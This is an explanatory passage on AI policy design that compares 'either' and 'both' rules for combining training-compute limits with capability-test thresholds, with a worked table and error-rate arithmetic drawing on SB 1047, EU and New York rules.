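A rule that combines two limits has to specify whether crossing one is enough to trigger it. Several versions of SB 1047 would have required evaluations of models that exceeded a set limit on compute or cost, or that had similar capabilities to models at the compute limit. The publication Transformer called this "a bit of a fudge" but defended it as a way to cope with changes in how developers train models.

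A rule might set a compute limit of 10^26 FLOP and a trigger of 60 percent on a hacking test. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, partly by distillation, and it scores 70 percent. An "either" rule would require safeguards because of the test score, but a "both" rule would not, because the model is below the compute limit. The table also shows what would happen if the developer had used more compute, built a weaker model or tested it badly.

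| Version of the model | Training compute | Measured score | Attainable score | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient and capable | 4 × 10^25 | 70% | 70% | Catches it | Misses it |
| Large but weak | 2 × 10^26 | 40% | 40% | False alarm | Correctly exempts it |
| Large and capable, but badly tested | 2 × 10^26 | 50% | 70% | Catches it | Misses it |
| Efficient and capable, but badly tested | 4 × 10^25 | 50% | 70% | Misses it | Misses it |

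Error rates can differ greatly between a rule that covers models flagged by either measure and one that covers only models flagged by both. Suppose the compute limit misses 30 percent of dangerous models and the test misses 20 percent. If the errors are independent, the "either" rule misses 6 percent of dangerous models and the "both" rule misses 44 percent. If the compute limit also wrongly flags 40 percent of harmless models and the test wrongly flags 10 percent, the "either" rule wrongly flags 46 percent of harmless models and the "both" rule 4 percent.

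Under the usual two-stage system, a model gets safeguards only if its training used enough compute to require testing and it then scores high enough on the tests, so safeguards follow a "both" rule. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP moves its system towards an "either" rule. New York's original bill moved towards a "both" rule by requiring a minimum cost as well as a minimum amount of compute, though its clause on distillation closed one of the gaps this created.

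An "either" rule is easier to justify when a false alarm leads only to a notification or a short test than when it requires years of security work. The rule also works only if someone tests the models below the compute limit, which brings back the expense the limit was meant to avoid. METR's cheap benchmarks would reduce that expense, but they are easier to saturate and may reveal less of what a model can do.

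The errors may also not be independent, because both measures can miss the gain from a new post-training method. The true miss rate under an "either" rule would then be higher than 6 percent. In its 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum listed how to use different thresholds together as an open question.
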